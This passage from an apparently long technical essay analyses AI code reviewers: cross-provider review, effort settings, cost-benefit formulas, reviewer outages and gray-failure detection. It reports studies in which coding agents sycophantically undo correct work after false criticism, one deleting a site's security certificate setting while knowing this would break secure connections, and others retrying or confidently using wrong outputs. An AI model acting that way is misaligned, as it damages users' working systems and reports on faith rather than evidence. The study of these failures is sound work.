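| Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%): 3 repaired, 3 broken | 96 (82.8%): 3 repaired, 13 broken |

Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 failed drafts, and Codex repaired 21. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten failed drafts. These results don't suggest that models are especially bad at catching their own mistakes, since the outside reviewer should then have had a clear lead on both sets of drafts. Claude's lead on Codex's drafts was modest and could reflect its greater programming skill.

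Repairing a draft is not quite the same as finding its defect, because the reviewer could solve the problem from scratch. The experiment also had no control in which a model simply tried again. At least one of Claude's repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing program from reading a solution. Contest problems fit in a single file, whereas the refund change affects a dozen files.

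A smaller study points the other way on who should review whom. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had Claude and Codex review each other's answers to 20 questions about a real codebase, such as where a bug was or which tests were missing. Six of Codex's ten reviews contained a finding that would have substantially improved Claude's answer, and two of Claude's ten reviews did the same for Codex's. Xu and Chen decline to rank the reviewers because a Claude model judged which findings mattered and the two reviewers had different tasks. They also had no same-model reviews for comparison. Overall, eight of the 20 reviews were useful, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

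Records from public repositories contain far more reviews, but they show how people reacted to the findings, not whether the findings were correct. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. Only 928 conversations began with an agent reviewing an agent's code, and in 94% of these the same agent wrote and reviewed the code. The other 56 conversations involved different agents and are too few to compare.

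The larger collection by Selvanayagam and Ghaleb contains many such pairs. For three of the four products that both write and review code, the reviewer left on average 58% to 65% more comments on its own product's pull requests than on those of other products. Most of this difference comes from a few heavily reviewed pull requests, and it is small or negligible for a typical one. The counts don't suggest that these products review their own code more leniently, though a review with many comments can still miss an important defect.

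### A more capable reviewer, or more effort

The effect of using another company's model is hard to separate from the effect of capability, because that model is usually stronger or weaker than the first. Song's outside reviewers did better the higher they ranked in their makers' product ranges. GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 27% to 29%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight, low-cost model, 24% to 27%. Flash did no better than Claude reviewing in its original conversation. Flash had the highest precision of any reviewer, so its findings were relatively trustworthy, but it found only 20% to 24% of the errors. A low-cost outside model therefore offers little protection if a team treats a lack of findings as approval. The difference in F1 between GPT-5.4 and Flash was suggestive (p = 0.02), but it would not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons Song made.

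Drawing on the contest experiment, Xiang told LeadDev that "you always want a more capable model to review your work". The results fit this advice, since Claude's reviews raised Codex's pass rate to 89.7%. But Claude reached 91.4% when it wrote the solutions alone, at about half the cost per task, so a team with access to a stronger model should at least consider letting it do the work.

More reasoning and checking can matter as much as a larger model. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers of the same 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. AI agents had written the patches, and all of them passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much it reasons and checks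 before answering. The reviewers could read the whole repository and run their own tests.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium | High | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 26 | 25 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 33 | 27 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 35 | 28 | $0.008 |

Haiku, the smallest model, accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than Opus did at low effort, for less than a fifth of the price. Some low-effort reviews involved almost no checking, and whenever a reviewer skipped its reasoning step, it approved the patch. At each effort setting, Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches.

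Even so, reviewers at the best setting approved 45% of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong, as among the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, about 9% of the patches that Opus approves at high effort would be wrong. These figures may understate the reviewers' accuracy, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check a requirement that wasn't in the original bug report. When Shen and colleagues excluded those patches, too few remained to confirm that extra effort helps Opus.

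A model's size, measured in parameters, is a poor guide to its quality as a reviewer. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked six models to accept or reject patches by GPT-5.4. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, rejected 28% of the defective patches, and the smallest, with 8 billion, rejected 70%. But the small model also rejected 75% of the good patches, compared with 19% for the large one, so its higher catch rate mostly reflected a greater tendency to reject patches. A team that compared the two only by the defects they caught would wrongly choose the small model.

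### What the reviewer can see and run

A reviewer that sees only the changed lines has trouble noticing what is absent. In the patches that Guo and colleagues studied, the most common defect was an omission, such as a missing check. One patch was supposed to make Django reject values other than true and false. It tested whether the value was in (True, False), but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through. The smallest model reviewed nine omissions like this and accepted every patch when it saw only the changes.

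The most obvious remedy is to show the reviewer more of the code. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changes. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. They added repository access and code execution together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

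Kumar got the opposite result from adding context. All eight models scored lower when their prompts included related code and test outlines as well as the changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a score that combines recall, precision and other qualities. The two results are compatible because the reviewers worked under different conditions. Kumar's models received a fixed text that was only slightly longer, and they could neither choose what to read nor run anything. OpenAI's reviewer could look up a suspect function and run code to check it. On this evidence, the shop should give a reviewer tools to explore the payment service rather than paste more files into its prompt.

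Including the original request made little difference overall in Song's experiment. Withholding it changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Flash. The differences were larger by task. Without the request, GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. Song did not test these differences for significance, but the drop on code fits the idea that code review depends on knowing what the code is for. For example, a reviewer that doesn't know the shop wanted partial refunds can't tell that code handling only full refunds is incomplete.

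Specific guidance can help a weaker model more than general context does. Guo and colleagues removed one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches. The smallest model caught 7% of these omissions unaided and all of them when the prompt named the missing piece. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) found that cheaper coding agents could repair violations of a project's design rules when an external checker pointed them out. In both cases, something other than the model had already located the defect. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an unchecked, software-generated list of possible omissions, it rejected 91% of the defective patches in one set, but also 86% of the good ones.

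Giving reviewers the results of good enough tests can remove this trade-off. When Guo and colleagues added the results of the benchmark's official tests, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches, and two of them judged all 122 patches correctly. But those tests also define which patches count as correct, so the results gave the reviewers the answers, and no team has such tests for new code.

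A team can have another model write the tests. Guo and colleagues tried this, keeping a new test only if the old code failed it because the requested behaviour was missing. Patches that failed the test were defective 82% of the time, and patches that passed were correct only 30% of the time. Since 74% of all the patches were defective, a reviewer learned little more from either result than from that overall rate. The tests were often too strict or too lenient. For the refund code, the model writing the tests would also have to anticipate late bank responses.

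## Net benefit: when acting on a review lowers risk

Finding a defect lowers risk only if somebody then fixes it correctly. Meanwhile the review costs money, its false alarms take time to check, and acting on a false alarm can break code that worked. A review is worth having when its expected benefit exceeds these costs:

p × r × f × L > C + n × K + h × D

On the left, p is the chance that the change contains a defect, r is the chance that the reviewer finds it, f is the chance that the fix is correct, and L is the loss that a correct fix avoids. On the right, C is the cost of the review, including any delay while the change waits for it. The reviewer raises n false alarms per change on average, and each costs K to check. The chance that acting on the review breaks something that worked is h, and D is the resulting loss.

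### One reviewer, two changes

Suppose the shop uses the same reviewer for its refund code and its help pages. The numbers below are invented, but the $3 cost per review is close to a published figure. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports $2.97 per review for the best reviewer tested.

| | Refund change | Help-page change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect (p) | 20% | 20% |
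| Chance the reviewer finds it (r) | 50% | 50% |
| Chance the fix is correct (f) | 90% | 90% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $5,000 | $100 |
| **Expected benefit** | **$450** | **$9** |
| Cost of the review (C) | $3 | $3 |
| Two false alarms, $20 each (n × K) | $40 | $40 |
| 1% chance of breaking sound work (h × D, with D = L) | $50 | $1 |
| **Net benefit** | **+$357** | **−$35** |

The review breaks even when a defect would cost about $540. The chance of a defect matters as much as recall. If a better implementing agent cut that chance from 20% to 5%, the same review would save only about $20 on the refund change.

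In this example, breaking sound work causes as much loss as missing a defect, so the condition becomes (p × r × f − h) × L > C + n × K. Higher stakes then favour the review only if it repairs more changes than it breaks. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts in the contest experiment by Xiang and colleagues, it repaired 3 of 116 and broke 13. That makes p × r × f 2.6% and h 11.2%, so acting on the review would do harm at any stakes, and more as the stakes rise.

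### Which findings to show

The rule that Trębacz and colleagues published, given in the first section, applies to a single finding. Rearranged, it is to show a finding when

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

If, for illustration, checking a finding takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another twenty, and a correct finding saves an hour, then acting on findings saves time overall when more than 37.5% of them are correct. If a correct finding saves ten hours, that threshold falls to about 5%. Trębacz and colleagues let each project adjust the balance in its instructions to the reviewer. They note that even a correct comment can have negative value, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

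The rule leaves out the cost of running the reviewer because the team has already spent that money by the time a finding exists. It has no separate terms for a bad fix or broken code, but a team could count a bad fix in the cost saved and broken code in the cost of a false alarm. The net benefit of the review is the total value of the findings shown minus the cost of running the reviewer, so a reviewer that shows only worthwhile findings may still not be worth running if it rarely has any.

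### False alarms when defects are rare

As the implementing agent makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the reviewer's findings are false. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short Python and Java programs, some with planted defects. When the models had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, they rejected 99.2% of the buggy programs and 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 12% of rejections are false alarms if 30 of every 100 programs are buggy, about 35% if 10 are, and about 85% if only one is.

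The experiment also gives rough values for f and h. The proposed fixes passed the tests for 93% of the buggy programs that the reviewers rejected, or 85% on the strictest test suites. When reviewers rejected correct programs, 29% of their edits broke the program or did not run. If ten programs in 100 were buggy, an agent that applied every edit without testing it would repair about nine and break one or two. If only one in 100 were buggy, it would repair 0.9 on average and break 1.7, which does more harm than good. The 29% is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 14% to 44%), and short programs with planted defects are much easier to review than real changes.

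Some apparent false alarms are correct. The reviewers at first seemed to reject 16% of the correct programs. Farrag then rechecked the programs and found real defects in 79 that the benchmarks had labelled correct. The reviewers had pointed out many of these defects.

### Reviewing again

In Song's experiment with planted errors, a second pass by the same model in the same conversation scored worst, with an F1 of 21.7% against 28.6% for one review in a new session. It was the only condition whose score differed significantly from the new-session review's.

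A second round can make a review less accurate, even in a new session. On the same planted errors, Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude review each artifact, ask the author questions, and review it again in another session with the answers. Recall rose from 53% to 61%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per artifact, and F1 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. These scores are higher than those in the previous section because Song used a different matching program. Song attributes the decline to pressure on the reviewer to report something new after it has found the easy errors. In early trials, some reviewers also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the artifact.

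Song's conclusion that one round is best holds for F1, but not always for net benefit. The second round found 0.37 new errors and added 3.24 false alarms per artifact. By the estimates above, it is worthwhile if finding each new error saves more than about four and a half hours. A second round would be wasteful for a help page but could be worthwhile for refund code, if somebody checks the findings before acting on them.

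### Deferring to a mistaken reviewer

An implementing agent that accepts every finding will damage correct work when a finding is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which the agent's work was already correct. The agent then received a message or file that wrongly blamed this work for a later problem. Its files contained evidence in favour of the work, but it could not reach the systems that held the facts needed to settle the question. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

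In Claude Code, the agent damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rate, and 60% with MiniMax M2.7, the highest. The rate with GPT-5.6 Sol was 48%. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a website's security certificate setting even though it had recognised that no replacement was available and that secure connections would stop working.

Acting on a code review is usually less risky, because an agent can check most claims about code. When Mao and colleagues told agents running on two of the more susceptible models not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check themselves, the damage rate fell from 42% to 13%. But the experiment did not test whether the rule also leads agents to reject valid criticism. *Thinking-in-Bets*, a study of how agents respond to feedback, measures both damage to correct work and failure to fix mistakes, because an agent that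 ignores all feedback would avoid the first error but never correct anything (*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026)).

Models also abandon correct answers when they debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because models often switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading other models' reasoning. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one small model gave up a correct answer 70% of the time on hard arithmetic problems. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65% of them to agents reinforcing each other's mistaken assumptions.

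*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. But an implementing agent and a single reviewer cannot form a majority when they disagree, so they need another way to decide.

A reviewer can defer too. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes trusted misleading change descriptions or code comments. Song describes a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later stages could see the earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them. It therefore seems sensible to tell the reviewer what the refund code is supposed to do, but withhold the implementing agent's argument that it works.

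The lecture from UT Austin recommends settling disputes with evidence. If the reviewer reports a bug, the implementing agent tries to reproduce the failure, then either fixes it and adds a test or shows that the report is wrong. The agents have a limited number of rounds, and reaching the limit does not count as approval. A person decides any serious disagreement that remains.

Letting the reviewer leave good code alone also helps. The contest experiment had no separate step for deciding whether a draft needed changes, and in one case Codex replaced a working method for tracking medians with a new one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to first decide whether to intervene.

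### When people check less

Adding a reviewer can change how carefully people read the code. Suppose a person working alone misses 50% of defects, and a reviewer is added that misses 60%. If the person stays equally careful and the misses are independent, 30% of defects get past both (0.5 × 0.6). But if the person relies on the reviewer and now finds only 10% of defects, 54% get past both (0.9 × 0.6), which is worse than having no reviewer. In this example, adding the reviewer lets more defects through if the person's detection rate falls below about 17%.

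Even relying completely on a reviewer can be an improvement if the reviewer is good enough. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. People had caught half of them in review and the other half only after the merge. Claude Opus 5 found 80% of the first group and 64% of the second within its top five findings. Together, people and Opus 5 would have found 82% of all the bugs. If people had stopped checking, Opus 5 alone would have found 72%, which is still more than the 50% that people caught before merging.

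These detection rates are well above those in the previous section, and they are rising quickly. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 48%. But the 50% for people reflects how the researchers built the benchmark, which also excludes any bug that nobody ever found. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where reviewers more often needed knowledge of the project to find a bug. People were also better than the models at spotting problems that make code hard to maintain, so a team that stopped human review would lose benefits that the bug count doesn't measure.

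Good evidence shows that human review has become less thorough as AI use has grown, but the evidence that AI reviewers are the cause is weaker. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. However, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled over the same period, and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. People may have checked less because they had less time, they trusted the AI reviewer, or the company no longer asked them to.

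The company's rates of reverted changes and follow-up fixes did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects.

People may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period. Some of the change could be justified trust in the agents, and the study did not test the effect of adding an AI reviewer.

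*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested that effect more directly in a controlled experiment with 29 developers, some of whom reviewed code alone while others started from an automated review. Those given an automated review kept 89% of the issues it listed and mostly looked at the parts of the code it mentioned. They found no more serious problems than the developers working alone. By contrast, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that after one company introduced an AI reviewer, the average number of human comments fell only from 0.31 to 0.28, which was not a statistically significant change.

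None of these studies shows a drop in human detection as large as 50% to 10%. But the experiment suggests an easy precaution for the refund code, which is to have the engineer read the change before seeing the AI reviewer's findings.

### Tests, or a better implementing agent

There is a good case for spending money on tests before reviewer agents. Once written, a test can run on every later change for almost nothing, and a failure gives the implementing agent something specific to fix. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models compiler errors and test results after each attempt at a programming problem. The reasoning models kept improving from round to round, although logical mistakes were much harder for them to fix than syntax errors or crashes.

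A better implementing agent can also be the cheaper option. In the contest experiment, having Claude review Codex's drafts cost about $1.40 for each additional problem solved. Having Claude write the solutions instead solved 23 more problems than Codex alone and cost 3.6 cents more per problem, or about 18 cents for each additional problem solved. More reviewers may not be the best use of a review budget either. Yang and colleagues improved bug detection by up to 5.8% with a prompt that encouraged the reviewer to explore further, for 10% more money. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

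The main reply is that tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. The refund code's tests leave out late bank responses, and a better implementing agent may overlook them too. Tests can also be broken without anyone noticing. Farrag found that one benchmark's released checking code defined its tests but never ran them, so it passed every program that loaded, including 252 buggy ones. In one round of rechecking, Farrag confirmed defects in 39 more programs that had passed the stronger tests used in the study. An AI reviewer had already named the defect in 29 of them.

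Reviews and tests work best together when the reviewer has to turn a suspicion into a failing test. The failure shows that the finding is real before anyone edits the code, which makes false alarms less harmful and damage less likely. But the test must run on the code under review. When Farrag let a coding agent run programs during its reviews, the agent executed commands in 171 sessions. In 168 of them it ran only its own rewritten version, which showed whether the rewrite worked but not whether the original was broken.

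For the refund change, the reviewer could write a test in which a simulated bank responds late, to show that the submitted code pays the customer twice. The shop can then keep the test, which will catch the same mistake in later versions even if no reviewer looks for it.

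## Missing verdicts: how a failed reviewer stops the work

A review reduces risk only if the implementing agent receives the verdict. When the shop's reviewer fails partway through the refund change, the implementing agent may wait for a reply that never comes, use up its budget on retries, edit correct code in response to an error message, or continue as if the change had passed. The outcome depends on the kind of fault and how the team has connected the two agents.

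### What the implementing agent sees

The implementing agent usually calls the reviewer as a tool, sending a request and getting a reply. It can't see why a review failed, so the table below groups reviewer faults by what the agent gets back. Studies of failing tools give some idea of how common each kind of fault is. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from the public repositories of 1,774 tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. About 14,800 of the discussions described a failure.

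| Reviewer fault | What the implementing agent sees | Closest kind of tool failure, with its share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login or used-up quota | An immediate error | Explicit error, 70% |
| Hang | Nothing | No response, 8% |
| Malformed or empty output | A reply it cannot use | Invalid output, 4% |
| Slow review | A reply about an older version of the work | Delayed response, 2% |
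| Gray failure | A normal-looking reply of lower quality | Wrong content, 14% |

These reports cover tools in general, so the shares may differ for reviewers. People are also more likely to report an error message than a slightly wrong answer, so the true share of wrong content is probably above 14%.

### Errors that a retry cannot fix

A network error often clears up by itself, unlike an expired login. The tests in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reflect this difference, with a second attempt working half the time after a timeout and never after a denied permission.

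Agents often fail to recognize that a fault is permanent. Iannillo and colleagues ran 25 tasks with two open-weight OpenAI models and three agent frameworks. They inserted faults in roughly the proportions they had found in the reports, where 91% were permanent. Across 1,350 runs, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.1 out of 10 without faults to 3.2 with them. In the reasoning they examined, the model typically guessed that it had used the wrong parameters or format, and it never worked out that a fault was permanent. After 21% of failed calls, the agent called the same tool again. In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, it did so at least three times in a row, and in the longest case 12 times. In one task, the agent noted that all three of its tools had denied access and that permissions might be the problem, then kept trying until it ran out of turns. The model with 120 billion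 parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than the one with 20 billion.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The study tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and inserted API, login and tool faults with a probability of 20%. Most models did nearly as well as without faults. These models were stronger overall, but the type of fault may matter more. If each call has an independent 20% chance of failing, a retry usually works, so an agent that treats every fault as temporary will do well, but retrying won't fix an expired login.

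An agent that misreads an error can also damage the code. The refund code logs in to the bank, so a reviewer error such as "authentication failed: token expired" might look like a finding about the bank login when it concerns the reviewer's own login. If the review script passes the error on as plain text, the agent may rewrite a bank login that worked. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, agents damaged correct work after receiving a message that wrongly identified it as the problem, which suggests the risk is realistic. A script can reduce this risk by returning errors separately from findings.

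### Silence and late replies

If the review is a blocking call, the implementing agent waits until it returns, so a reviewer that hangs also hangs the agent. A time limit on the whole task is not enough, because the two agents share it. Suppose the shop allows an hour for the refund change and the reviewer hangs 20 minutes into the task. The implementing agent loses the other 40 minutes, and the harness may then stop it with files half edited. Iannillo and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task in their experiment, and the larger model failed to finish 20 runs with faults. At least 18 of these ran out of time, though repeated attempts may have used up some of the 50 minutes.

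A separate time limit for each review protects the agent's time, but a verdict may then arrive after the harness has given up on the review and the agent has changed the code. Anthropic's managed review takes 20 minutes on average, long enough for an agent to rewrite much of a change. A late approval is dangerous if the double refund entered the code after the reviewer read it, and a late rejection may send the agent back to problems it has already fixed. Each verdict should therefore name the version the reviewer read, so that the harness can ignore the verdict if the code has since changed.

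### Unusable replies that count as clean reviews

Song's experiment with planted errors shows that a failed review can be mistaken for a clean one. Of the 540 sessions with reviewers from other companies, five timed out or crashed, and nine returned output that the analysis program could not read. Song first scored all 14 as reviews with no findings, and excluded them only after auditing the session records. Excluding them raised GPT-5.4's F1 score with access to the original request from 30.9% to 32.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's score without access from 24.6% to 27.0%. Flash's apparent gain from working without the request rose from 0.9 to 3.0 points.

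In an automatic merge rule, the same mistake would let unreviewed code through.

### Twenty compulsory reviews

Song's 14 failures are 2.6% of the sessions, which seems tolerable for a single review. But suppose the shop requires a review after every group of edits, 20 in all, and the agent cannot continue without each verdict. If each review fails independently with probability q, the chance that all 20 verdicts arrive is

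(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.974²⁰ ≈ 59%.

With one retry per review, a verdict is missing only if both attempts fail. If the retry is independent of the first attempt, that happens with probability q², or about 0.07%, and the chance of getting every verdict rises to

(1 − q²)²⁰ ≈ 98.7%.

Requiring fewer reviews also helps. Without retries, a task that requires five reviews gets all its verdicts 88% of the time, compared with 97% for a task that requires one.

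The failure rate depends heavily on the reviewer. GPT-5.4, which found the most errors, failed in five of 180 sessions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in none. Flash failed in nine, eight of them among the 90 sessions without the original request. At a rate of eight in 90, only 16% of tasks with 20 reviews would get every verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears much safer, though 180 sessions without a failure are compatible with a true rate of about 1.7%, at which more than a quarter of such tasks would lose at least one verdict. A team can measure its own rate by logging every review it requests and counting those that return no usable verdict.

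### Retries during an outage

The 98.7% figure assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as any other call. The probability that a verdict is still missing after one retry is q × c, where c is the chance that the retry fails given that the first attempt did. If c is 50%, 1.3% of reviews still fail, and 77% of tasks get all 20 verdicts. If c is 100%, only 59% do, the same as without a retry.

During an outage, c is close to 100%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported login errors in Codex that disrupted functions relying on GitHub accounts, including code reviews. IsDown's *Github Connector Errors for ChatGPT Web and Codex* (2025), which reproduces the company's timestamped notices, dates the first to the afternoon of 11 December. More than 26 hours later, engineers were still restoring the connection and warning of further errors. An agent that retried once a minute for that long would have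 made about 1,600 calls. Changing the refund code or improving the reviewer's prompt could not have fixed the login.

Outages can also return after they seem to be over. On 23 July 2026, a network fault caused errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the API for some users over nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) reports that service recovered after three and a half hours, but its infrastructure provider's automatic protection against attacks then caused a second wave of errors. Two days later, a faulty configuration broke the service that handles logins for all three products. Engineers removed the configuration within an hour, but an automated system reinstalled it about an hour and a half later (OpenAI, 2026). A successful retry is therefore weak evidence that the next 19 reviews will work.

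Retries can also fail together without an outage. If a change is too large to review within the time limit, the second attempt will probably time out as well. A retry is more likely to fix malformed output, because a model's output varies from run to run, but the failures Song reported were concentrated in one condition, which suggests that some prompts cause more failures than others.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 reviews fail independently, but in an outage they tend to fail together. At the same average failure rate, fewer tasks would then lose any verdicts, but an affected task may lose most of them.

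### Adding a second provider

A team that requires approval from another company's reviewer also depends on that company's service. The work can continue only when both agents are available, which happens with probability

P(both available) = A × B + Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the shares of time that each is available and the covariance measures how far their outages coincide. Suppose each is available 99% of the time. If both run on one company's service and share every outage, the pair is available 99% of the time too. If they run on separate services with independent outages, the figure falls to 98%, or about seven more hours of stoppage in a 30-day month.

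The covariance therefore has opposite effects on detection and availability. A team wants the two models' mistakes to coincide as little as possible, but when the work needs both agents, the team is better off if their outages coincide. During the OpenAI outage of 23 July, a compulsory OpenAI reviewer would have added little delay for an affected Codex user, because Codex was already failing. A Claude user with the same reviewer could have lost hours while Claude was working normally.

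The benefit of using different model families may be small. In the earlier example, it reduced the share of defects that both reviewers miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. That could easily justify a few hours' delay for refund code, but hardly for help pages. The conflict also mostly disappears if the team lets work go ahead when no verdict arrives (fails open), although some changes then go unreviewed.

Whether two agents come from the same company only roughly predicts whether they will have outages at the same time. OpenAI's *Issues related to Codex Web, Code Reviews* (2025) reports a 56-minute partial outage of Codex's web version and code reviews on 9 December 2025. An agent using another OpenAI product may have kept working while its Codex reviewer was down. Reviewers from different companies can also fail together if they both read the code through GitHub. In July 2026, a partial failure of GitHub's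 API disrupted Codex's pull request reviews for about three hours, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for GitHub-dependent ChatGPT and Codex workflows* (2026). A backup reviewer from another company would not have helped if it needed the same API.

### Faults in the messages between agents

A working reviewer can still be useless if messages to or from it go astray. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied this with 100 tasks, including web tasks, office work and software repairs. They used three models and three ways of organising the agents:

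- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor gives the worker its task, then checks the evidence and decides.
- **Flat:** the agents work as in the sequential version, but the worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent.

The researchers dropped, delayed, shortened, altered or replayed messages, and 15,882 of these faults took effect. The flat workflow still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. In 1,408 cases comparable across every model and workflow, switching to the flat workflow recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching to another model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5%. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two fairly small Qwen models. A frontier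 model might recover more, but it still could not use evidence it never received.

Almost all of the flat workflow's advantage came from faults that occurred after the worker had produced its evidence. When the handover to the verifier was lost, the flat workflow's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other workflows. When the fault came earlier, the difference was less than one point, because both paths carried the same damaged or missing information. Retries have the same limit. In one test of the sequential workflow, fetching the evidence again rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, and none when it also affected the new one.

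But the flat workflow succeeds by bypassing the verifier, so it doesn't ensure that anyone has checked the work. In a related test, every flat run with a fault completed its task, yet in 97.2% of those runs at least one agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

Damaged messages are harder to notice than missing ones. Zhou and colleagues had complete records for 8,335 failures, and 20.7% of them gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% for messages that were readable but incomplete, 26.3% for altered messages and 10.0% for replays of old ones. It was zero for missed deadlines and for evidence that never arrived. These figures partly reflect a strict standard, since a run could count as a failure if it gave the right answer without the required evidence. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar pattern with faulty tools. The best of its five agents passed 105 of 120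 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. When agents failed, they usually used wrong outputs with confidence instead of crashing.

Suppose a reviewer finds five defects in the refund code, but its message arrives incomplete and the implementing agent receives only the first two. The agent fixes those two and has no reason to ask for more. If every review begins with the number of findings, the receiving program can detect that some are missing.

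### Gray failures

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the cloud computing term "gray failure" for an agent that stays online and replies in the right format but does its job worse than usual for a sustained period. A single wrong verdict does not count, since healthy reviewers also make mistakes. Possible causes include a fault in the service that runs the model, an overfull context, a broken tool and a change of the underlying model.

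A gray failure can look the same as a review that found no defects. In a small security audit by Song, one model reported no defects in a 3,100-line code library under two of three prompts, although the model otherwise worked normally. Song could not tell whether the library had none, the model had missed them, or its output had failed.

MeshHeal detects gray failures by having agents review one another's work and comparing the scores over time. Another agent with the relevant ability scores each output three times, from 0 to 1, and the system takes the median. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores disagree strongly, two reviewers score the output, exchange explanations and score it again. If their average is still too low, they write a corrected version. The correction protects the current task before the system has enough evidence to judge the agent that produced the output.

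The system then calculates the agent's shortfall, which is the average recent score of healthy agents on the same kind of task minus the agent's own score. It averages the last eight shortfalls to get x̄ and compares the result with the normal variation among healthy agents:

z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p₂₅, 0.10).

Here m is the median of the healthy agents' average shortfalls and p₂₅ is their 25th percentile. When z is 1.2 or more, the system puts the agent on watch and has two reviewers check everything the agent produces. After two consecutive z values of 2 or more, the system stops giving the agent ordinary work.

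Suppose healthy agents score 0.9, and an agent that used to match them starts scoring 0.5. Each new output has a shortfall of 0.4. If m is zero and the healthy agents vary little, the denominator of z is 0.10. After three weak outputs, x̄ is 0.15 (3 × 0.4 / 8) and z is 1.5, so the agent goes on watch. The fourth raises z to 2.0. The fifth raises it to 2.5, and the system isolates the agent. An isolated agent becomes eligible for a trial task after every ten tasks, and good results let it return in stages.

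Chen and colleagues tested this with six agents on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge questions. They simulated gray failures by replacing the model behind two of the agents with a much weaker one, which also made those agents worse at reviewing others. During the failures, MeshHeal answered 83.9% of questions correctly, using 51,000 tokens per task. Symphony, the most accurate alternative, runs several plans in parallel and takes a vote. It answered 80.7% correctly, using 115,000 tokens per task.

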